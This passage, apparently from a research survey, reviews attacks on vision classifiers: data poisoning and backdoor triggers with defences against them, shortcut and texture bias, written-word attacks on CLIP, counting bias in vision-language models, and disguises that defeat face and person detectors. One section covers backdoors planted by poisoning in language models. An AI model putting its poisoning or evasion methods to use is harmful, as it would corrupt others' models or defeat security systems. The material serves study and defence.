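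Gradient matching also worked on ImageNet. Changing 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 succeeded in 80% of trials against a network trained from scratch, and preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The attack is larger than the percentage suggests, because all the poisoned images come from the category that the attacker wants the target mistaken for. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per category, so 0.05% of the whole set is about half of that category.

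Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network of unknown design on a customer's data. The attacker's label was among the top five answers in all five runs but came first in only one, even with a larger budget of 32/255.

### The same attacks under common conditions

Each group had tested its attack in its own way. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first repeated the original tests as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common training method, with random crops and flips. It fell to 7% when they only mirrored the target photograph, which would be a problem for an attacker trying to hide a real car or face that a camera will see from many angles. Some of the supposedly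 clean poison images were also visibly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

They then compared six attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 trials for each. In the "last layer" tests, the victim retrained only the last layer of a network that had learned its features from other data. The attacker either had a copy of that network or had to craft the poison on a different one and rely on it transferring.

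| Attack | Repeat of original test | Last layer, network known | Last layer, network unknown | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (surrounds the target's features with several poisons) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope (also centres the target among them) | not repeated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not repeated | not tested | not tested | 26% |
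| Clean-label backdoor (adds a patch to images made hard to classify) | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (imitates the features of a patched image) | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The bullseye attack succeeded ten times as often when the attacker had a copy of the victim's network. Anyone who downloads a popular public network and retrains only its last layer gives attackers this advantage. For networks trained from scratch, only gradient matching was a serious threat on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues report somewhat higher figures on the same benchmark, from 30% when they designed the poison against one network to 41% when they used six networks of three kinds. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the data. On a larger set of photographs, the bullseye attack succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch, and gradient matching 32%.

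Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an attack's success could change considerably with the size of the training set, even when the poisoned share stayed at 1%. Two attacks that each poison 1% of the training data are therefore not necessarily comparable.

### A checkerboard too faint to notice

Correctly labelled backdoors did poorly in that comparison, but newer ones are much stronger. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger that slightly brightens and darkens alternate pixels. A poisoned photograph of an aeroplane keeps the label "aeroplane", so the network could ignore the trigger and rely on the wings. The trigger therefore has to stand out from the normal variation between photographs.

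In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Yang and colleagues turned this into a formula for how much a pattern stands out, where gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1:

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels and the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants (this β is unrelated to the one in feature collision). Two neighbours can differ by at most 2, and a checkerboard reaches this limit for every pair, so no other pattern scores as high except the same checkerboard with its signs reversed. The attacker doesn't need to train a network or see any data to design it.

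On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images with pixel changes of 10/255 gave an attack success rate of 95.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. A single poisoned image gave 74%. The trigger worked at most 5.2% of the time on an unpoisoned network, so the poisoned networks had learned it from the poison. Seven earlier attacks with the same pixel budget and the same 20 images succeeded at most 10% of the time. The small number of images explains part of this gap. Narcissus, an attack from 2023, succeeded 0.5% of the time in this comparison, but it reached 91% with 500 poisoned images and its own default settings in tests by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*.

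The checkerboard worked less well on transformers, a newer type of network. On one of them, the trigger succeeded 36% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 54% with 100. On larger ImageNet photographs, an 84% success rate required poisoning 40% of the images in the chosen category. On CIFAR-10, strongly blurring the input reduced the success rate to nearly zero, although a coarser checkerboard and 100 poisoned images brought it back to between 51% and 71%. The attacker also has to alter individual pixels of the input file, whereas the BadNets trigger was a note stuck on a sign.

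### Filtering out the poison

Defenders can try to delete training examples that look unlike the rest. In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues calculated upper limits on the damage an attacker can do after such filtering, assuming the clean data is plentiful and has no influential outliers. Two image datasets were well protected, but on a set of film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The following year Pang Wei Koh, Steinhardt and Percy Liang got past several filters by placing poisoned examples close together, so that none looked isolated. With 3% poison they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching also evades such filters. The features of their poisoned images were spread out like those of clean ones, so filters detected them little better than random guessing would.

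In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry proposed spectral signatures, a method for finding poisoned images as a group. The defender collects the features of all training images with one label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and deletes the images farthest from the average in that direction. Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the average features of the poisoned images are far enough from those of the clean images.

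How far is enough depends on the number of poisoned images. If they make up a share r of the images with that label, and the two averages are a distance d apart, the poison adds r(1 − r)d² to the variance along the line between the averages. This has to exceed the natural variance of the clean images, s², before the poison can dominate, so roughly

d > s / √(r(1 − r))

When r is 10%, the gap must be more than about 3.3 times s. In the CIFAR-10 checkerboard attack, 20 of the 5,000 images in the chosen category are poisoned, so r is 0.4% and the gap must be nearly 16 times s.

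Poisoning 10% of a category doesn't guarantee detection either. Han and colleagues tested SPECTRE, a refined version of the method, against backdoors at that level. It cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 12%. The rate stayed at 90% for another attack, which selects the most effective images to poison and marks them with a BadNets patch. Yang and colleagues tried PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector made for correctly labelled poison, on the checkerboard. It flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 74% of the clean ones.

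### A guarantee from voting

In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi described another defence, deep partition aggregation, which gives a guarantee without requiring the defender to find the poison. The defender divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and lets the classifiers vote on every new input. An added example goes into only one group, so it can change only one vote.

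Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 140 choosing "stop sign", 80 "speed limit" and 30 something else. "Stop sign" leads by 60 votes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which shortens the lead by 2. After 29 poisoned examples the result is at worst 111 to 109, and the answer is still "stop sign". A thirtieth could produce a tie. In general, if the lead is L votes, the answer stays the same for up to (L − 1)/2 poisoned examples, rounded down.

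The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and it also applies to inputs that carry a trigger. But it means only that the poison doesn't change the answer, which may be wrong even without it. If the defender assigns images to groups by their content, altering an image can move it from one group to another. This affects two votes, so a lead of 60 votes withstands only 14 altered images.

More groups mean more votes but fewer training examples for each classifier. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 classifier would learn from only 200 images. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, while the attacks in the 2020 benchmark used 500.

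### Defending with confirmed examples

Two defences from 2026 assume that somebody has already caught part of the attack. Han and colleagues start with 22 CIFAR-10 training images that an expert has checked, two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two poisoned ones. Training an ordinary classifier on 22 images would lead it to memorise them. SAGE instead compares every other training image with the 22, using features from a network trained on different data, and calculates

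share of poison = Σ exp(τ × similarityⱼ) × gⱼ / Σ exp(τ × similarityⱼ)

where gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and both sums run over the 22. It deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. The scale τ makes close matches count for much more than distant ones. If τ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all of the clean ones scores 0.83, although the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones by ten to one.

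Against feature collision, the bullseye attack and gradient matching, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials afterwards. It deleted at most 2% of the training set, though between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. EPIC, an earlier defence, also limited one version of gradient matching to a 5% success rate, but it deleted 40% of the data. Networks trained from scratch after cleaning with SAGE were about 90% accurate, compared with 95% before. The training settings probably caused this drop, because accuracy fell by nearly the same amount with a defence that deleted only about 225 images.

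SAGE was less effective against backdoors, where it reduced attack success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. It also depends on finding the first two poisoned images, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of correctly labelled poison. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the examples assumed to be clean, or if an attacker deliberately makes the poisoned images unlike one another.

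A defender with enough examples may be able to work out the trigger itself. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asked whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that nobody else can reconstruct, just as only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature. Kaneko proved that this is impossible if information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples produces a model that misbehaves when the rule is met, so observing when it misbehaves gives a classifier for the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy. The attacker also can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too complicated for any practical learner.

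Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. When the trigger was a value of 512 or more at one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the backdoored models and the copies stayed at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

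This argument assumes the defender has full access to the model and already knows which inputs are triggers. Kaneko also tried to get examples of triggers from an existing program that searches a model for likely ones. The examples were good enough when the trigger combined up to eight text strings, but in most runs with ten strings, 10,000 examples were not enough.

The proof does not cover correctly labelled poison, in which the altered images can carry information about the trigger. It also does not cover an attacker who sets the weights directly, as the dishonest trainer in *BadNets* could. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how such a trainer could use a digital signature to plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect.

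## Unusual poses, textures and written words, 2018 onwards

A photograph can fool a classifier even when nobody has altered its pixels or tampered with the training data. The fruit classifier described earlier called a red apple a cherry because its rule for "apple" worked only on ordinary apples. Classifiers trained on more than a million photographs have made similar mistakes with overturned buses and cows on beaches.

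### Cows on beaches and sheep in empty fields

In 2018 Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona submitted photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can learn to count grass as evidence of a cow.

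To measure the effect, the researchers used pictures from camera traps, which automatically photograph passing wild animals. Their network misclassified 19% of new pictures from the cameras that had supplied its training images, and 41% of pictures from cameras in other places. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8% and 20%, so the background mattered. The error rate was still more than twice as high in new places as in familiar ones, perhaps because lighting and viewing angle also differ between cameras.

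The same year, Janelle Shane, a scientist who writes a humorous blog about AI, noticed that captioning software labelled green hillsides as having sheep when there were none. She asked Twitter users for pictures of sheep in odd places. The software tended to label sheep as cats if they were indoors and as dogs if someone was holding them, and it labelled goats in trees as birds. These anecdotes give no error rate, but they fit what Beery and colleagues measured.

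In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues named the problem shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the usual test and fails when conditions change. In their illustration, a network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars appear only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. The network can get every picture right by location alone, even in a test set with the same arrangement. Testing it on a star in a moon's corner can reveal the shortcut.

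### A cat with elephant skin

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had run the best-known test of this kind. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly.

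Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Texture alone may have been enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how the parts of an object fit together, had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs. To prevent networks from relying on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The small-patch network scored only 10% on the repainted images. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape 81% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test, so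 the preference for texture came from the training images rather than the network's design.

The table shows how the training images affected ResNet-50's performance on ordinary photographs. The last column gives a standard score for finding objects in a scene.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
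| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network trained only on repainted images also performed better on most distortions, including noise and low contrast but not blur, even though its training images contained none of them.

### Disputes over the texture test

The usual score in this test is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise when it gets worse at recognising textures without getting better at recognising shapes.

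Many of the images are also hard to make out. For example, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard. Kim and colleagues showed the test's images to 88 people, who agreed more about the shapes (0.73) than the textures (0.29), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When convolutional networks, the type that Geirhos and colleagues tested, could answer with any ImageNet label, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. Kim and colleagues also made clearer images that show a shape or a texture alone, and on these the networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. These networks can therefore use shape, but the two figures don't show a preference because they cover different categories (clocks among the shapes, strawberries among the textures).

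In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small outlines such as a beak or a wheel rim. *The Shape of Events* (2026) states the objection that a preference in the conflict test does not by itself prove reliance. The two findings may be compatible. A small patch can contain an eye as well as fur, and a network that recognises eyes regardless of where they sit on the head would do well on ImageNet and still miss the cat's outline.

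Other training choices also affect whether networks favour texture or shape. Katherine Hermann and colleagues found in 2020 that random cropping, a routine step in training, makes networks rely more on texture, while blurring and colour changes make them rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still favour texture, and that training them with the help of language makes them rely more on shape.

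Current vision-language models also differ from people in the level of detail they rely on. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the coarse, blurry part of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, while four open models did so between 42% and 60%. Telling the models which part to look at raised how often they chose it, but only to 68% at most. The choice between coarse and fine therefore seems to be partly fixed before the language model processes the instruction. Training a few extra inputs for the image encoder, without changing its weights, made the models choose the intended part much more often.

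Accuracy alone can hide such differences. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared which distorted photographs people and models got wrong. Of the models, vision-language models made the errors most consistently similar to people's, but people's errors still resembled one another's more than they resembled any model's.

### Familiar objects in odd positions

Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2018) used a program to turn and move 3D models of familiar objects and then produce pictures of them. A network misclassified 97% of the possible poses of objects that it recognised in their usual poses. One network classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Two other ImageNet networks also misclassified almost all the poses that fooled it, and a detector trained on a different collection misclassified 75.5% of them. But the 97% figure gives every pose equal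 weight, including poses that are rare in practice, such as an overturned bus.

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, tests the same weakness with real photographs. They paid people to photograph objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The set has 50,000 pictures, including some of chairs lying on their backs. It covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet categories. Classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on pictures of those 113 kinds than on ImageNet. Ali Borji objected that many of the photographs show several objects, so a classifier might name the wrong one. Cropping each picture to the intended object raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 points, which left most of the drop unexplained.

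Accuracy can also fall on pictures that weren't meant to be strange. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but their ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning had fitted classifiers to the particular images in the old test set, because progress on those images should then have brought little progress on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that classifiers don't cope well even with a small increase in difficulty.

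They had tried to prevent such a difference by asking about ten workers whether each image showed the object named, and matching the two sets by the share who agreed. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that this step was flawed because ten votes are a noisy measure. An image that only half of all workers would accept still gets at least seven votes out of ten 17% of the time. The new candidates came straight from a photo-sharing site and included many doubtful images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered the old ones. More of the new images therefore got their seven votes by luck. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could attribute all but 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 to the way the researchers had chosen the images, rather than to a weakness of the classifiers.

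Models that learn from images and text have closed much of the gap on these tests. The table compares ResNet-101, trained only on ImageNet, with CLIP, as tested by Alec Radford and colleagues in 2021, and CoCa, which Jiahui Yu and colleagues at Google published in 2022. ImageNet-A is a set of real photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks got them wrong, so the similar ResNet-101 was likely to score low.

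| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| New ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.7% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 90.2% |

People recognise about 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so CoCa had matched human accuracy on them. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures, and images that are unusual for an ImageNet network may have resembled some of CLIP's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test images in 2023, a CLIP model trained on the rest kept most of its accuracy.

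Objects in unusual poses remained difficult for longer. In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that people recognised them very well, but image classifiers and the leading vision-language models other than Gemini 1.5 did not. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to the networks' level, so recognising an upside-down object may take extra processing that a single pass through a network does not provide.

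### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP had a new weakness in that an attacker could change its label for an object by attaching a handwritten word, without knowing the model's weights. In March 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI photographed an apple, which CLIP labelled "Granny Smith" with 85.6% confidence. When they stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, CLIP labelled it "iPod" with 99.7% confidence.

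To classify a picture, CLIP converts it and a set of captions, such as "a photo of an iPod", into lists of numbers of the same length, then chooses the caption whose list points in the direction most similar to the picture's. It multiplies each similarity by about 100 before applying softmax, so with two captions, a lead of 0.05 in similarity gives 99.3% confidence. A small shift in similarity can therefore switch CLIP from one confident answer to another.

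Reading helps CLIP with its training task, because captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover. Goh and colleagues found units in the network that responded to photographs of spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Such a unit is useful for finding a caption about spiders, but its output doesn't show whether the picture contains a spider or just the word. A written name is another shortcut, like the grass around a cow. The choice of captions also matters. The best answer would have been an apple with a label on it, but none of the available captions described that.

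Training against small pixel changes does not remove this weakness and may make it worse. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including CLIP encoders with adversarial training. One test used 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached. The adversarially trained encoders correctly classified 31.6% of these photographs and 34.2% of ImageNet-A, doing worse than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP2, a newer encoder trained on different data with a different loss, did best overall.

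Jia and colleagues also had a program evolve descriptions of odd scenes, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. They then used the descriptions that most often fooled a classifier to generate pictures. CLIP classified 38% of these pictures correctly, although it had only ten animals to choose from. The study covers image encoders and fairly small models, not the large commercial systems of 2026.

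The answers of newer vision-language models depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gavrikov and colleagues printed the name of one object across a picture of another and asked which option best described the image. People chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, so they too sometimes chose the printed word. Gemma-4-12B chose the object 93.4% of the time, and models in the Qwen3.5 family ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. When the question asked specifically for the object or for the text, the four models reported in detail gave the requested one at least 96% of the time. Unlike CLIP in Goh's test, they can distinguish a word from an object, but the attack can still work when the question is vague.

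### Dogs with five legs

Altered pictures of familiar things can show whether a model's answers depend on the picture or on what is normally true. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, checked the results by hand, and asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. The models had answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but they were right only 2.1% of the time on the altered animals. Over seven kinds of picture, including logos, flags and chessboards, they averaged 17% correct, and about three quarters of their answers would normally be true.

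A simple classifier that used only the output of vision encoders got the leg counts right 95% of the time, so the information had reached the language model and faulty visual encoding does not explain the errors. Removing the background raised average accuracy over the seven kinds of picture from 17% to 38%, which suggests that the background helps to trigger the stock answer.

Later models have the same problem. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images and 15.1% on altered ones, with 84.5% of its answers matching what is usually true. But it got 85.1% of the altered industrial images right, so the effect depends heavily on the subject.

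In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though each of their answers was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. Models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, such as a leg, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

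Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Warning the 16 models that some images might be altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found a larger benefit from reasoning, but accuracy levelled off at about 40% and then fell as the models reasoned for longer.

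Some developers have made much more progress than others. In the score table for ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, Seed2.0 Pro scored 77.4% on Vo and colleagues' test, compared with 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. General ability doesn't explain these differences, because GPT-5.2 scored within two points of Seed2.0 Pro on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures.

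Training on similar images might explain them. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that got none of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right, although they counted almost perfectly on animal pictures that didn't create a misleading expectation. After training on simple computer drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, they got 22% to 35% right. The improvement was smaller and less consistent on altered logos, flags and other objects, so a model can get better at counting the legs of strange animals without learning to check its expectations against the picture.

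## Disguises and decoys against face and number-plate recognition, 2010–2026

Since 2010, artists, designers and researchers have tried to fool the classifiers used in camera surveillance with make-up, glasses, hats and printed clothes, and more recently with patterned frames around number plates. Many of these inventions fool some program, but whether they hide anyone's identity depends on which program the camera uses and its task.

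### Finding a face and matching it

A face recognition system first has to detect a face by finding it in the picture and drawing a box around it. The software then straightens the face, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. To match the face, the system compares this list with the lists for known people, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.

A phone compares its user's face with one stored face, while a police watchlist system compares each passer-by with thousands. If a disguise prevents detection, the system has no face to match. If the system still detects the face, the disguise has to change the 512 numbers enough that the system finds no match or picks the wrong person.

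The American artist Adam Harvey tried to defeat face detection with *CV Dazzle*, a project he began in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. Harvey explains that almost all face recognition at the time relied on one detector, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones had published in 2001. The project is named after the "dazzle" patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War to disguise their size and direction.

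The Viola–Jones detector moves a small window across the picture, at many sizes, and classifies the contents of each window as "face" or "not face". Its features are differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles:

feature = (sum of pixels in one rectangle) − (sum of pixels in the rectangle next to it)

One useful feature compares the brightness of a strip across the eyes with that of a strip across the upper cheeks, because the eyes are usually darker. Suppose the cheeks have an average brightness of 150 and the eyes 90. The cheeks are then 60 brighter per pixel, which is typical of a face. If someone darkens their cheeks to 80 and covers one eye with pale hair, raising the eye strip's average to 120, the cheeks become 40 darker than the eye strip, which is not typical of a face.

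The sums are quick to calculate. The program first makes a table in which each entry is the total of the pixel values above and to the left of that point. It can then get the sum for any rectangle, however large, from the four entries at its corners.

To save more time, the detector applies its features in 20 to 25 stages and rejects a window as soon as it fails one. This also makes the detector fragile. If each of 22 stages passes 99.5% of ordinary faces, and the stages are independent, about 90% of faces pass them all. If make-up lowers the pass rate to 50% at five stages, about 3% of faces pass all 22.

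Harvey used a program to generate the images that the detector scored as most face-like. These images showed how much the detector relied on dark eye areas, symmetry, the bridge of the nose and the shadow beneath it. He then designed hairstyles and make-up that reversed or interrupted these patterns. Five of the looks were tested against four versions of the detector, and they blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The test used posed photographs with even lighting, and Harvey warns that overhead light changes the shadows and therefore the result.

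Neural networks replaced this detector in security systems between about 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 Harvey has advised against using the first five looks. A neural detector combines many learned features instead of requiring a face to pass a fixed sequence of contrast tests, so strong evidence from one part of the face can make up for a missing eye. Its training images also include blurred, badly lit and half-covered faces. WIDER FACE, a common training collection, has nearly 400,000 labelled faces, many in such conditions. Harvey designed two new looks in 2020 to disturb how a neural network represents the geometry of the face, but the published results cover only the first five.

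Writers still test old looks on new phones and report that CV Dazzle doesn't work. Harvey replies that it is a technique, not a pattern, and that he never designed the original looks to defeat face matching. "Any article failing to mention a specific algorithm should be dismissed," he writes. This is fair, but someone who doesn't know which algorithm a camera uses can't know which look to wear.

People still used the looks in protest. In August 2019, after news that a private developer had used face recognition around King's Cross station, four artists in London founded the Dazzle Club, which held monthly silent walks in face paint. One of the founders, Anna Hart, called this "exploring hiding by making ourselves more visible" in Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement*.

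Harvey and the design studio Hyphen-Labs also made HyperFace, a decoy fabric with blocky patterns that a detector counts as faces. Freethink describes this as lowering the software's confidence in the wearer's real face. But a detector like Viola–Jones scores each window of the image separately, so the patterns don't change the real face's score. Decoys could still help if a system processes only a few faces per picture and picks the wrong ones.

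### Patterned glasses and T-shirts

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked the matching stage with patterns printed on glasses frames. They calculated the patterns from the gradient of a face recognition network, as in an adversarial patch. In one test, the network identified a man wearing the glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. This was a white-box attack, and the researchers took the pictures indoors under controlled lighting, with the wearer close to the camera.

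Adversarial clothes usually target programs that detect whole people rather than recognise faces. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a shirt to make the detector YOLOv2 miss its wearer. Cloth is harder to use than a glasses frame because it creases as the wearer moves. The researchers filmed someone in a shirt with a checkerboard print, measured how the corners of the squares shifted, and optimised the adversarial pattern over many such distortions. They also corrected for the difference between on-screen and printed colours.

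The pattern succeeded 74% of the time when the researchers added it to video digitally and 57% when somebody wore it on a printed shirt. An earlier pattern, designed for flat cardboard, succeeded only 18% of the time on a shirt, so planning for creases made a large difference. The detector still found the person wearing the newer pattern in more than four frames out of ten. A system that tracks people through a video may be able to keep following someone after detecting them in a single frame.

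A single printed patch can lose most of its effect when filmed from another angle, as Hu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). They designed a texture that covers the whole garment, so that an effective part faces the camera from any side. The T-shirts, skirts and dresses they made with it fooled person detectors in physical tests.

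A shirt that defeats a person detector doesn't necessarily protect its wearer from face recognition, because many face recognition systems search for faces directly, without first finding the body.

### Thirty-nine people at a gate

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of disguise on people who were walking. Six product designers, who were not told how the technology works, spent two hours imagining ways to avoid recognition and produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 of these on themselves in spring 2021, using open-source software, and 19 defeated every combination of camera and model. All 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks that left these visible failed, and so did most make-up.

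From these results the team made seven disguises:

- three snoods, which are tubes of thin tights fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses
- dusty safety goggles, added after a researcher wearing a pair couldn't unlock a phone
- glasses that shine light towards the camera
- a "halo hat" with white lights under the brim
- a "rainbow hat" that casts moving coloured light on the face

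In a first trial, 14 people walked through a hall, a corridor and a mock access gate. At the gate, both models tested recognised everyone who wore no disguise. In the hall, where the camera was high in a corner, and in the unevenly lit corridor, only one of the two recognised more than 70% of undisguised faces. Poor camera placement therefore reduced recognition even without a disguise.

The main study used the gate, where recognition was easiest. The 39 participants were 22 white people, 9 people from India, whom the researchers call brown, and 8 black people from Nigeria. Each walked towards the camera undisguised, then in each of the seven disguises, with the three that emit light tested both on and off. The software took two frames per second, compared every face it found with one portrait of each participant, and identified the person in the video as the participant with the most matches.

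Petrelli and colleagues ran all 429 videos through 54 combinations of detector, model and distance measure. The table shows the best result for each disguise, first with these older models and then with three newer ones that the team tested in January 2024. Each cell gives the figures for white, brown and black participants, in that order.

| Disguise | Recognised by older models | Recognised by newer models |
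|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 89 / 88% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Halo hat, light off | 82 / 89 / 88% | 91 / 100 / 100% |
| Halo hat, light on | 55 / 78 / 75% | 45 / 100 / 88% |
| Dusty goggles | 40 / 44 / 43% | 68 / 89 / 38% |
| Snood with crosses | 48 / 56 / 50% | 95 / 100 / 100% |
| Snood with lines | 18 / 33 / 25% | 76 / 100 / 62% |

The bare-face figures are close to the 89% a commercial system achieved in a 2022 British police test on London streets. With the older models, the lined snood was the best disguise for white participants and at least tied for best in the other two groups. The trial had no plain snood, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lines rather than from covering the face. The pattern must have mattered somewhat, since the snood with crosses hid people less well.

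These results overstate how well the software would work in practice, because a real system would use one configuration, not the best of 54 for each disguise. Many configurations recognised nobody in a snood. The percentages also seem to leave out people whose faces the software never found. For white participants in the blob snood, the best configuration found only six faces in all the videos and matched two correctly. Its accuracy is given as 33%, which is two of the six faces, not two of 22 people.

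Switching on the halo hat reduced the number of people recognised by six out of 22 among white participants, but by only one out of nine and one out of eight in the other groups. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that bright light washes out the nose and outline of a pale face but brings out the features of a dark one. They also say that the lit hats made black participants easier to recognise, but their best-case figures don't support this for the halo hat. For the rainbow hat, recognition of black participants rose from 62% to 75% when the light came on, but that is a difference of one person and is still below the 88% for bare faces.

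The team had also weakened some disguises for comfort. Glasses with ultraviolet lights had worked very well in the laboratory but were bulky and had trailing wires, so participants wore a version with a few points of ordinary light.

### Newer models and larger databases

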